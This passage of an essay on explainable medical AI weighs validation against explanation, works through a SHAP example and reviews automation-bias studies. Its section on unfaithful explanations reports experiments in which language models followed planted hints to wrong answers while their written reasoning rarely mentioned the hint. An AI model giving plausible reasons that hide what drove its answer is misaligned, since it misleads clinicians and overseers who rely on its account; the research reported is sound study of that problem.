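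Opponents can reply that doctors are answerable for their advice and also err differently from models. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that a tired radiologist's mistakes are scattered, while a model tends to fail the same kinds of patients in every hospital that uses it. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested the model and found that it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Hatherley notes that one model can influence millions of decisions, far more than any doctor can.

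These are good reasons to check AI more strictly than people, but they favour validation over explanation. A doctor reading explanations one patient at a time is unlikely to notice that a model fails a whole group. Researchers find such failures by comparing large numbers of predictions with patients' outcomes. Grote mentions a reply by Günther and Kasirzadeh that better supports transparency. They argue that technical malfunctions result from poor design choices, and that people must be able to examine the technical details to correct them. But this demand falls mainly on developers and auditors, and a clinician could meet the duty to defend without seeing those details.

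### The argument from evidence-based medicine

London's position sits comfortably with evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks randomised trials above expert opinion and theories about mechanisms. Holm argues that the same movement, properly understood, supports the Explanation View:

1. Evidence-based medicine requires a doctor to combine the best research evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values.
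2. Clinical expertise includes interpreting the evidence and judging how it applies to this patient.
3. Respect for the patient's values requires shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient exchange information and weigh the options together.
4. They cannot weigh a recommendation properly unless they know why it is better for this patient than the alternatives.
5. A validated black box does not give that reason.
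6. So where shared decision-making applies, validation is not enough, and the output needs an explanation.

Holm illustrates this with a case from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the expected side effects. She will want to know why the system ranks such drastic surgery above the alternatives, and telling her that the system is very accurate does not help her choose.

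Holm accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a system solely because it has been validated, since not every medical decision calls for shared deliberation. A plausible example is software that sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans.

The argument is persuasive that the patient needs a reason, but it is less clear that the reason has to be an explanation of the output. The woman wants to know how much the larger operation would reduce her chance of dying or of the cancer returning, and clinical studies can answer that better than a list of the factors that influenced a model. In support of this doubt, Blackman and Veerapen argue that a doctor who has other knowledge about the treatments can use it to explain the recommendation, while a doctor without that knowledge has no way to judge the system's explanation and must rely on the system's test results anyway.

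This overlooks one way an explanation can be useful. A patient's record may contain hundreds of facts, and the doctor may not have noticed which one matters. If an explanation showed that an inherited mutation had weighed heavily in the system's ranking, the doctor could look up the studies of women with that mutation and discuss them with the patient. The studies would justify the operation, but the doctor might not have looked for them without the explanation. Explanations are therefore valuable in some shared decisions, but this does not make them a condition of every justified use of the system.

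Grote doubts that patients gain much from explanations of individual outputs, which are usually pictures or statistical summaries that are hard to interpret. Grote would rather patients learn how the system works in general, from the clinician or a consent form.

### Due diligence and epistemic responsibility

Holm also appeals to the clinician's epistemic responsibility, meaning responsibility for the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a decision. The clinician chooses which evidence to present and combines the system's output with other information about the patient. Holm argues that anyone who holds clinicians responsible for this should give them the means to do it, and explanations seem to be part of those means.

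In support, Holm observes that a treatment decision always involves values. A patient called Hannah might refuse a treatment because it would end an activity she cares about, a choice that statistics can't determine. This would still be true if the system's output could be explained perfectly, so it shows that a clinician must do more than pass on the output, but not what the clinician has to know about it.

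Grote worries that clinicians may fail to exercise due diligence, the care a professional must take before acting, if they base treatment on a prediction while knowing nothing of the factors behind it. Blackman and Veerapen respond that diligence depends on the whole decision process, and that a careful process can still end badly. On their view, a clinician who weighs a black-box output against the examination, the other tests and the patient's history has been diligent, just as they would be in weighing a guideline's advice.

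Their response works well for the woman with headaches, as long as there is evidence from the artery to weigh. It works less well when a risk score alone decides what to do. A ward doctor who moves a patient to intensive care only because a score has risen can do little more than check the data and find out how often such scores have been correct in similar patients. Whether that would satisfy a court depends on the legal standard of care. It is a respectable defence to colleagues, but with an explanation the doctor could learn something they had no other way to find out, such as that the score had risen because of one doubtful blood result.

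### Giving up some accuracy for a model that doctors can follow

Developers can also avoid the problem by building an interpretable model, whose path from input to output a person can follow. But London, quoted in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is assurance that other benefits to patients outweigh the loss of accuracy. The paper also cites a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

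Hatherley and colleagues answer that patients benefit from what doctors do with a system. People often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, especially when they find the algorithm opaque. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a black box detects 90% of cases and an interpretable model 85%, but doctors act on 80% of the black box's correct alarms and 95% of the interpretable model's. The black box then leads to treatment for 72% of the patients who need it, and the interpretable model for about 81%. With other numbers the black box could do better, and better training might persuade doctors to accept more of its correct alarms. The example still shows why accuracy alone is not enough to choose between the models. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that interpretable models will sometimes do better.

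Requiring interpretable models may also sacrifice less accuracy than London supposed. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as neural networks on structured data with naturally meaningful features, which is common in medicine. Blackman and Veerapen object that requiring interpretability rules out some possible models, so the best one left cannot be better than the best one overall. This is correct, but a hospital chooses among the models that developers have built, and the most accurate of those may be interpretable.

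Images are the harder case. Grote describes an interpretable network, built by Barnett and colleagues, that judges breast lesions by comparing parts of a mammogram with typical examples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of cancers from harmless lesions, radiologists scored 0.91 and the network about 0.84. Grote notes that nobody had compared the network with a similar one that didn't have to be interpretable, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making it interpretable. Grote would still generally choose a model that people understand and that performs steadily in different hospitals over one that does very well in some conditions and fails badly in others.

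### Positions between the two views

An approach called relative explainability bases the explanation required of AI on what medicine already expects elsewhere. Blackman and Veerapen quote a statement of it that uses a drug's package insert as the model. The insert tells patients about possible side effects, and according to the statement, asking much more of AI would be a double standard. The difficulty is choosing the right comparison. If a diagnostic system is compared to a drug, it needs only a good insert. But Theunissen and Browning observe that such systems often serve as a second opinion, and a doctor who asks a colleague for one expects to hear reasons.

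Theunissen and Browning want what they call an institutional explanation, which would tell clinicians why the people behind a system deserve their confidence, including how they chose its aims and training data, how they worked with its users, and when they will test it again. One of them knew a patient who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when a system predicted that another round would make her cancer much less likely to return. Her doctors pressed her to accept but could not say how the developers had trained the system, which cancers it predicted best, or when anyone had last evaluated it. To weigh the benefit against more months of misery, she needed to know how much to trust the prediction.

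An institutional explanation goes further than Durán and Jongsma's indicators, which Theunissen and Browning think focus too much on design and laboratory testing. It would have given the chemotherapy patient much of what she lacked. In Ursin and colleagues' scheme, however, it reduces epistemic opacity but not explanatory opacity. A hospital could give the same institutional explanation for all 116 flagged patients in the screening example, and it would support the 98 false alarms as strongly as the 18 correct flags.

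*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends explanations of individual outputs against critics who want to abandon them. Rudin had argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model completely would be the model. Hatherley et al. reply that science often uses literally false models to understand real things. Holm gives the example of the ideal gas law, which describes gases usefully although no real gas obeys it exactly. If an explanation lets a doctor predict how the output would change with a different blood pressure, the doctor has learned something about what the output depends on.

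They concede that an explanation of an output does not prove the output correct, but say it can be part of the evidence a clinician uses to justify a decision, alongside an institutional explanation and facts about the system's reliability. This division is sensible and sets a lower standard for explanations than the Explanation View does, but explanations must still be roughly faithful. Hatherley and colleagues mention a manager who rejects a proposal for selfish reasons and blames the budget. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but anyone who believes it was the manager's reason will expect a different answer once the money arrives. A doctor with an unfaithful explanation will be wrong about the model's next output in the same way.

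A heat map shows which area mattered but not what the model responded to there, so clinicians tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Holm discusses this further risk as the interpretability gap and suggests adding a written description of the relevant features. Experiments on whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions have had mixed results.

### Whether a doctor can know that the output is true

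Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that an opaque system may not give a doctor knowledge even if it is reliable. Their example is a doctor who uses one to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. Many philosophers hold that nobody can know something by luck. A person who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief but does not know the time. One way to capture this is a safety condition, under which a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false.

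Schmidt and colleagues propose a version called Safety*, which they apply from the doctor's own perspective. AI systems sometimes malfunction, the doctor cannot check this output, and a mistake could be very serious. As far as the doctor can tell, the belief could easily be false despite good evidence that the system is generally reliable, so the doctor was lucky if the prediction is true.

If doctors could not know something from an AI system's output without an explanation of it, much of what they ordinarily know would also be in doubt. Laboratories occasionally mix up blood samples, and a doctor cannot see that from the number on the report. If doctors nevertheless know their patients' potassium levels, it must be because of the checks around the test, such as repeating a surprising result. Similar checks around an AI system might then give doctors knowledge without an explanation of the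 output.

A doctor can also defend some decisions without knowing that the patient is ill. In the screening example, ordering a second test requires only good grounds for thinking that the probability of illness is about 16%, while removing a breast requires much more. *Beyond Automation*, a framework for medical responsibility, also ties the standard to the decision. Its test is whether a probability can reasonably count as knowledge "for this decision, in this patient, under these conditions".

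### When the model changes

Test results apply to the version of a system that researchers tested. Models lose accuracy when patients, equipment or record-keeping change, so developers retrain them on new data. Hatherley argues that this retraining creates update opacity, in which even experts cannot say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. A doctor might see two patients a month apart who are alike in every relevant respect, and get different diagnoses for them because the system was updated in between. Two hospitals that had updated their copies separately could also get different diagnoses for such patients on the same day.

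An update can improve a system overall and still introduce new mistakes. Suppose the old version diagnosed 90 of 100 patients correctly and the new one diagnoses 92 correctly. The new version might correct 8 of the old version's 10 errors but misdiagnose 6 patients whom the old version got right. Hatherley describes a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which here is 84 out of 90, or 93%. Doctors who have learned when to rely on the old version will not expect the six new errors, and research on human-AI teams has found that a team's accuracy can drop sharply after an update until users adjust.

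The usual explanations and reliability tests do little to show how an update has changed an AI system. A heat map explains only the current version's output, and a new validation study may show that the updated version is better on average without showing where it has become worse. Hatherley considers explanations that compare the two versions, and "update cards" that list what has changed. But comparative explanations would still be approximations, and the cards might overload doctors if updates came every few days.

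Hatherley also considers whether this is another double standard, since experts change their minds and committees revise guidelines. But an expert whose advice has changed can usually say why, although frequent, unexplained changes to the advice on protective equipment early in the Covid-19 pandemic confused doctors and made them distrustful.

A clinician may have to defend a decision long after the AI software has been updated. If a hospital committee asks in November about an angiogram a radiologist ordered in March because the software marked a scan, the current version may no longer mark that scan, and its test results will not apply to the version the radiologist used. To show that relying on the mark was reasonable, the radiologist will need a record of which version made it and the test results for that version.

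## Whether explanations help clinicians challenge wrong advice

If the software's mark on the woman's artery is a false alarm, a good explanation should help the radiologist see the mistake. To do this, the explanation must reflect what the model responded to, and the radiologist must be able to judge whether that was a good reason to mark the scan. Many of the explanations researchers have tested fail to meet one of these conditions.

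### What the methods produce

Explanations of risk scores usually rely on feature attribution, which divides the credit for a score among the facts about the patient. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show which facts mattered most for patients very similar to the original. SHAP, the other common method, divides the gap between the patient's score and the average score among the facts.

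For medical images, the most common explanation is the heat map, or saliency map, which software often makes by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that these maps are often noisy and can look quite different after a tiny change to the image. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, gives cleaner maps but may colour a broad region instead of the part of the lesion that matters.

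A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, such as "with a normal blood result, this patient would have scored 20%". For a scan, the explanation would be an altered picture of the same patient, which another AI model has to generate. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) caution in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that this picture may not be medically plausible. Their own system estimates the age of a foetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with prototypes, which are parts of images from its training, so its explanation amounts to "this looks like a 30-week foetus". The system makes its estimate through this comparison, whereas LIME and SHAP explain an output after a model has produced it.

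Language models may add a short written justification to their answers or produce a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that leads up to the answer. Doctors find such text much easier to read than a bar chart of SHAP values, but it is the hardest kind of explanation to check against the model.

### Sharing out a risk score

SHAP borrows its rule from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are facts about the patient, and the winnings are the points by which the patient's score exceeds the baseline. The credit for fact i is:

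φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of facts, S is a group of facts that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the facts in S. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The last bracket is how much fact i adds to the output when it joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. So the rule adds the facts one at a time, in every order, and averages what each fact contributes.

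In an invented example, a score estimates the risk that a patient on a ward will deteriorate. The baseline is 10%. A raised lactate, a blood result that can mean the tissues are short of oxygen, brings the score to 30% alone. New confusion alone brings it to 20%. Together they bring it to 50%.

| Order in which the model receives the facts | Lactate adds | Confusion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then confusion | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 20 points (30% to 50%) |
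| Confusion, then lactate | 30 points (20% to 50%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 25 points | 15 points |

The credits add up to 40 percentage points, the gap between 10% and 50%. The doctor may conclude from them that the lactate accounts for more of this score than the confusion does, and is the first thing to check. A blood sample left too long before analysis can give a falsely high lactate. If that happened here, the doctor has a specific reason to challenge the score.

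But the doctor cannot get the corrected score by subtracting lactate's 25 points from the 50% score. Without the raised lactate, the model would give 20%, not 25%. Lactate alone adds 20 points and confusion alone adds 10. Having both adds another 10, which Shapley's rule splits equally between them. Another model might give 35% for lactate alone, 25% for confusion alone and 50% for both. Its SHAP values would also be 25 for lactate and 15 for confusion, yet with a normal lactate it would give 25%. The doctor could not distinguish the two models by their SHAP values. A counterfactual explanation would give the corrected score directly.

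The credits do not show that 50% is the right score, or that a drug to lower the lactate would make the patient safer. They also depend on the comparison group. If the developer took the baseline from intensive care patients with an average score of 40%, the credits would add up to only 10 points.

Twenty facts can form more than a million groups, so for larger models SHAP software often estimates the credits instead of calculating them exactly. The developer must also choose what the model receives in place of a missing fact. Developers often use values from other patients, which can produce combinations that no real patient has.

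### Why an explanation can misrepresent the model

A post-hoc explanation is unfaithful when it misdescribes what the model's output depended on. LIME's weighted sum, for example, is a linear approximation of a model that may be highly nonlinear. If the score jumps when lactate passes a threshold, the weights will depend on how many of the altered copies fall on each side, so generating the copies differently could produce a different explanation of the same score.

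Heat maps can have even less to do with the model. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc explanations, acknowledge a 2018 study in which Adebayo and co-authors obtained intuitively reassuring explanations for untrained models. A radiologist who is reassured by the colour on the artery might therefore have been equally reassured by a heat map of a network with random weights.

A language model's written reasons are part of its output and do not necessarily describe how it reached its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues steered a model's answers with features that its explanations never mentioned. Researchers have since tested newer models by adding a line that hints at one answer, seeing whether the model switches to it, and checking whether the written reasons mention the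 hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, models that write out long chains of thought acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as the correct answer, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

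A doctor can unintentionally give an AI a hint by typing "I think this is a pulmonary embolism, do you agree?" This hint is weaker than what the researchers supplied, but the AI may still return a fluent argument for pulmonary embolism that is shaped largely by the question. A doctor who then presents that argument to a colleague as independent support is largely repeating their own opinion.

Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out the material behind one reasoning step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the hints provide, because a patient's history often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could use one clue and still reach the same answer without it.

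Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, addressed this problem by examining the reasoning text as well as the answer. They changed medically important details in exam questions. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about mountain sickness, the small model Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases. Two clinicians checked 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually acceptable. But it is worrying that the reasoning did not account for a detail that a doctor would expect it to address. These were mostly small models, much weaker than the ones doctors were using by 2026, so the 72.9% figure may not apply to those stronger models.

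Estimates of faithfulness also depend on who or what judges the responses. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic classifier rated 69.7% of responses as faithful and another rated 82.6%. The same study found signs that models mention hints more often in their preliminary reasoning than in the final answer, which may be all that a doctor sees. Some researchers reject the premise of these tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An account can indeed leave something out and still be accurate about the steps it includes, but if the omitted hint changed the answer, a doctor who relies on the account will be badly misled.

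*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that clinical language models often gave less faithful explanations for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The paper compares this to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will often be right without having thought about the patient. Someone has to change the facts of the case and see whether the answer and the reasons change with them, because reading an explanation closely will not show whether it is faithful.

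### Skin lesions judged by doctors and laypeople

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped clinicians tell good advice from bad. Researchers test this by giving people both correct and incorrect advice. They can then measure accuracy when the advice is right, accuracy when it is wrong, and how confident people feel. An explanation may improve one of these measures while making another worse.

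In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. The AI system classified 10 of the 12 photographs correctly. Some participants saw only its prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process pictures. GPT-4V was justifying a separate system's prediction, so its text did not explain how that system worked.

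| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written reasons made people follow the system more, whether or not it was right. For one harmless but unusual mole that the system had called melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole was asymmetrical. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so a layperson had no obvious reason to doubt the text.

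Because the system was usually right, written reasons still gave the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. If the effects in the table stayed the same, that advantage would disappear once the system's accuracy fell below about 58%. A system that does well on average could fall below this level for some groups of patients, and for them written reasons would be worse than the prediction alone.

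The 153 primary care physicians in the study had a harder task. They looked at photographs of many skin diseases and listed up to three diagnoses for each, with no other information about the patient. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written reasons, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

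The physicians had very little accuracy to lose, so this result is weaker evidence of their resilience than Xu, Hu and colleagues take it to be. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the software's wrong diagnosis scores zero both times. The comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice. The students were more likely than the physicians to show a pattern of being right only when the AI was right. The physicians who showed this pattern had been less accurate without AI, so the doctors with the most to gain from the system were also the easiest to mislead.

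### Accuracy when the advice is right

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI, while the others received a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning from the language model GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis.

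The paper concludes that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but its figures give only limited support for this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis did so between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the few words that came with it were correct. Much of the benefit of the reasoning probably came from cases where GPT-4 was right. It was right in 80% of cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses somewhat more readily when they saw the reasoning. The reasoning brought no significant benefit in cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, although a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the output still favoured it.

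Radiologists also paid surprisingly little attention to the quality of the reasoning, accepting correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94.0% of the time when it contained mistakes. Accepting a correct diagnosis for a wrong reason may not harm the patient, but a radiologist who repeats that reason to a neurosurgeon will defend the decision poorly.

The benefit of correct advice also depends on what the doctor already knows. In a chest X-ray study summarised by Nicolson and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues found that explanations could help physicians who were not experts in the task, but experts did not improve significantly. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists.

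When explanations improve on a bare prediction, they tend to add a few points of accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) found that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 2.8 points over AI without explanations. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Senoner and co-authors in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at identifying lung lesions. Both figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, but Senoner and co-authors also found that explanations made experts more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. In the lung task, radiologists could look at the coloured area and see whether it contained a lesion.

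### Accuracy when the advice is wrong

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept automated advice even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong this bias can be in medicine. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

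In 2020, Philipp Tschandl, who later co-wrote the skin-lesion study, and colleagues had also reported that faulty AI could mislead clinicians about skin cancer at every level of expertise. According to Nicolson and colleagues, a later experiment by Jacobs and colleagues on choosing antidepressants found that explaining incorrect recommendations made clinicians' decisions worse. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations lead clinicians to trust bad advice.

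Training doctors to be critical of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each physician had six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For one group, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group given unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

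The scoring in this trial comes closer to measuring whether physicians could defend their decisions than a count of correct diagnoses would, because reviewers also marked whether they gave appropriate evidence for and against each diagnosis and proposed sensible next steps. Wrong advice lowered this score, which included the quality of their reasons. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

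A doctor may reach the same wrong diagnosis as the software independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated possible diagnoses for every consultation but showed them to the physician during only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who could not. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study leaves open how much the assistant misled physicians. Seeing the suggestions raised the share of consultations in which the physician's top three diagnoses included the correct one from 62.3% to 74.6%. One author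 works for the company that makes the assistant.

The same caution applies to Spitzer and colleagues' figures. Some of the radiologists who agreed with GPT-4's mistakes would have made the same mistakes without it, because a scan that misleads a model may well mislead a person too.

The order in which clinicians see the case and the advice may also matter. In the skin-lesion study, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher when they saw written reasons before making their own diagnosis. Yet the order made no significant difference to their final accuracy. By contrast, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped more if doctors received them before forming a hypothesis. An early suggestion can make a doctor think of a disease they would have missed, but it can also keep them from considering others.

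A warning about the reliability of AI advice may help clinicians more than another argument for the diagnosis. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings came from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. The cues directed physicians to the recommendations that needed a closer look, but the trial did not compare them with explanations, and the ratings would be less useful if all the models made the same mistake.

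### Confidence and acceptance

Explanations can make clinicians more confident without making them much more accurate. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of foetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with an AI model's predictions, and finally with prototype explanations as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions and 14.3 with the explanations, but only the first improvement was statistically significant. Confidence rose by a small but statistically significant amount at both steps. Some participants did worse with explanations than without, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. Participants who said the explanations had helped tended to improve.

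The model's own estimates were off by an average of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy them. But the clinicians were not trained to estimate age by eye, and a clinician who always copies a model cannot catch its mistakes.

The skin-lesion study had more favourable results on confidence. Written reasons raised physicians' confidence by about 3.5 points, while the prediction alone did not raise it significantly. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI, so without AI, how sure physicians felt was almost no guide to whether they were right. The stronger correlation is a benefit, even though written reasons did not make physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did. For laypeople, written reasons weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

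Some studies measure whether clinicians accept the advice, which does not show whether the explanation helped. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before operations. They were more willing to accept the system's recommendation when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with no explanation or only SHAP values. The clinical explanation was probably easier to use, but greater acceptance is an improvement only when the recommendation is right. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), a study with laypeople and medical students, found that the format of an explanation often affected comprehension and trust more than its content did. Hatherley and colleagues mention an experiment by Eiband and co-authors in which explanations with no information about the recommendation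 produced about as much trust as real ones.

### What test cases leave out

Most of these experiments are vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written or pictured cases instead of patients. Researchers can plant errors safely and know the right answer, but clinicians lose their usual ways of checking advice. The physicians in the skin-lesion study, for example, could not touch the skin or ask how long the rash had been there. In practice, doctors may catch more errors than the experiments suggest because they can order another test or call a colleague. They may also catch fewer, because they may be tired after a night shift and don't have researchers watching them.

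The researchers also chose how often the advice was wrong. The rate was about one in six for laypeople judging skin lesions, three in ten for most of the mammograms and one in two in the trial in Pakistan. If a system in ordinary use made far fewer mistakes, doctors might stop looking for them, or they might learn over months which patients it gets wrong. A session with 6 or 20 cases cannot show which happens. Some experiments also used GPT-4 or GPT-4V, which are much weaker than the models available in 2026, so they are a poor guide to how often current systems would be wrong and how convincing their mistakes would look.

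Little research has examined how explanations affect real clinical decisions. Nagendran, Festor and Faisal (2024) noted that few studies of explanations involved clinicians, and that even fewer examined how physicians behave in realistic settings. Of the 20 studies in the review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, none tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or changed a decision because of them. A broader review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 33 studies that measured the effect of explanations on trust, and 24 of these reported an improvement. Only six measured safety, with two positive results, two negative, one mixed and one showing no effect.

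*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for automation bias in real care by comparing the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot before the consultation with those of doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. It does not show that they would have noticed a wrong assessment, because doctors who ignore advice can write the same notes as doctors who check it carefully.

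## Whether a clinician and an AI system can disagree as peers

When software marks an artery that a radiologist has read as normal, the radiologist has to decide how far the mark should change their mind. If another radiologist had made the mark, philosophers would call this a peer disagreement, meaning one between equally competent parties with the same evidence. Philosophers dispute how much a peer's contrary opinion should lower one's confidence. Writers on medical AI have borrowed their theories but disagree about whether an AI system can be a doctor's peer, superior or neither.

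### Splitting the difference

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) describes five friends who agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total equally. One calculates in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have divided many bills this way, and when their answers differed, they were right equally often. Neither is unusually tired, and neither has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the first diner should lose confidence in $43 until the two answers seem about equally likely.

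She might reply that the answer is $43, so her friend must have slipped this time. Christensen grants that the friend's answer is evidence that the friend made a mistake, but it is equally strong evidence that she did. Before doing the sum, she would have said that if they disagreed, each was equally likely to be wrong. She also knew that she would still find her own calculation convincing in that case, so finding it convincing now gives her no new reason to favour herself. Christensen concludes that people should judge who probably made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. If their own error explains the disagreement as well as the other person's would, they should move towards the other person's opinion.

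A radiologist who followed this advice could not dismiss the software's mark as a false alarm because they judged the artery to be normal. They could still point out that the software often marks harmless branches by mistake, because that does not depend on their own reading of the artery.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) uses the term "equal weight view" for the position that a person should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as their own. Elga contrasts a peer with a "guru", an adviser to whom a person defers completely. Even with a guru, a person who has extra evidence should believe what the guru would believe if the guru had that evidence too. This qualification matters in medicine because a doctor often knows things about the patient that the software does not.

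Christensen also gives a medical example, in which two doctors in the same practice examine a gravely ill patient and study the same records. Only two theories could explain the symptoms. Theory A is simpler, and theory B fits the data slightly better. One doctor puts the probability of A at 65% and the other at 35%. The treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. If the first doctor calls both opinions reasonable and admits that the evidence supports the colleague's equally well, it seems wrong to put the patient through that pain on the strength of their own opinion. The first doctor must either find fault with how the colleague weighed the evidence or become less confident.

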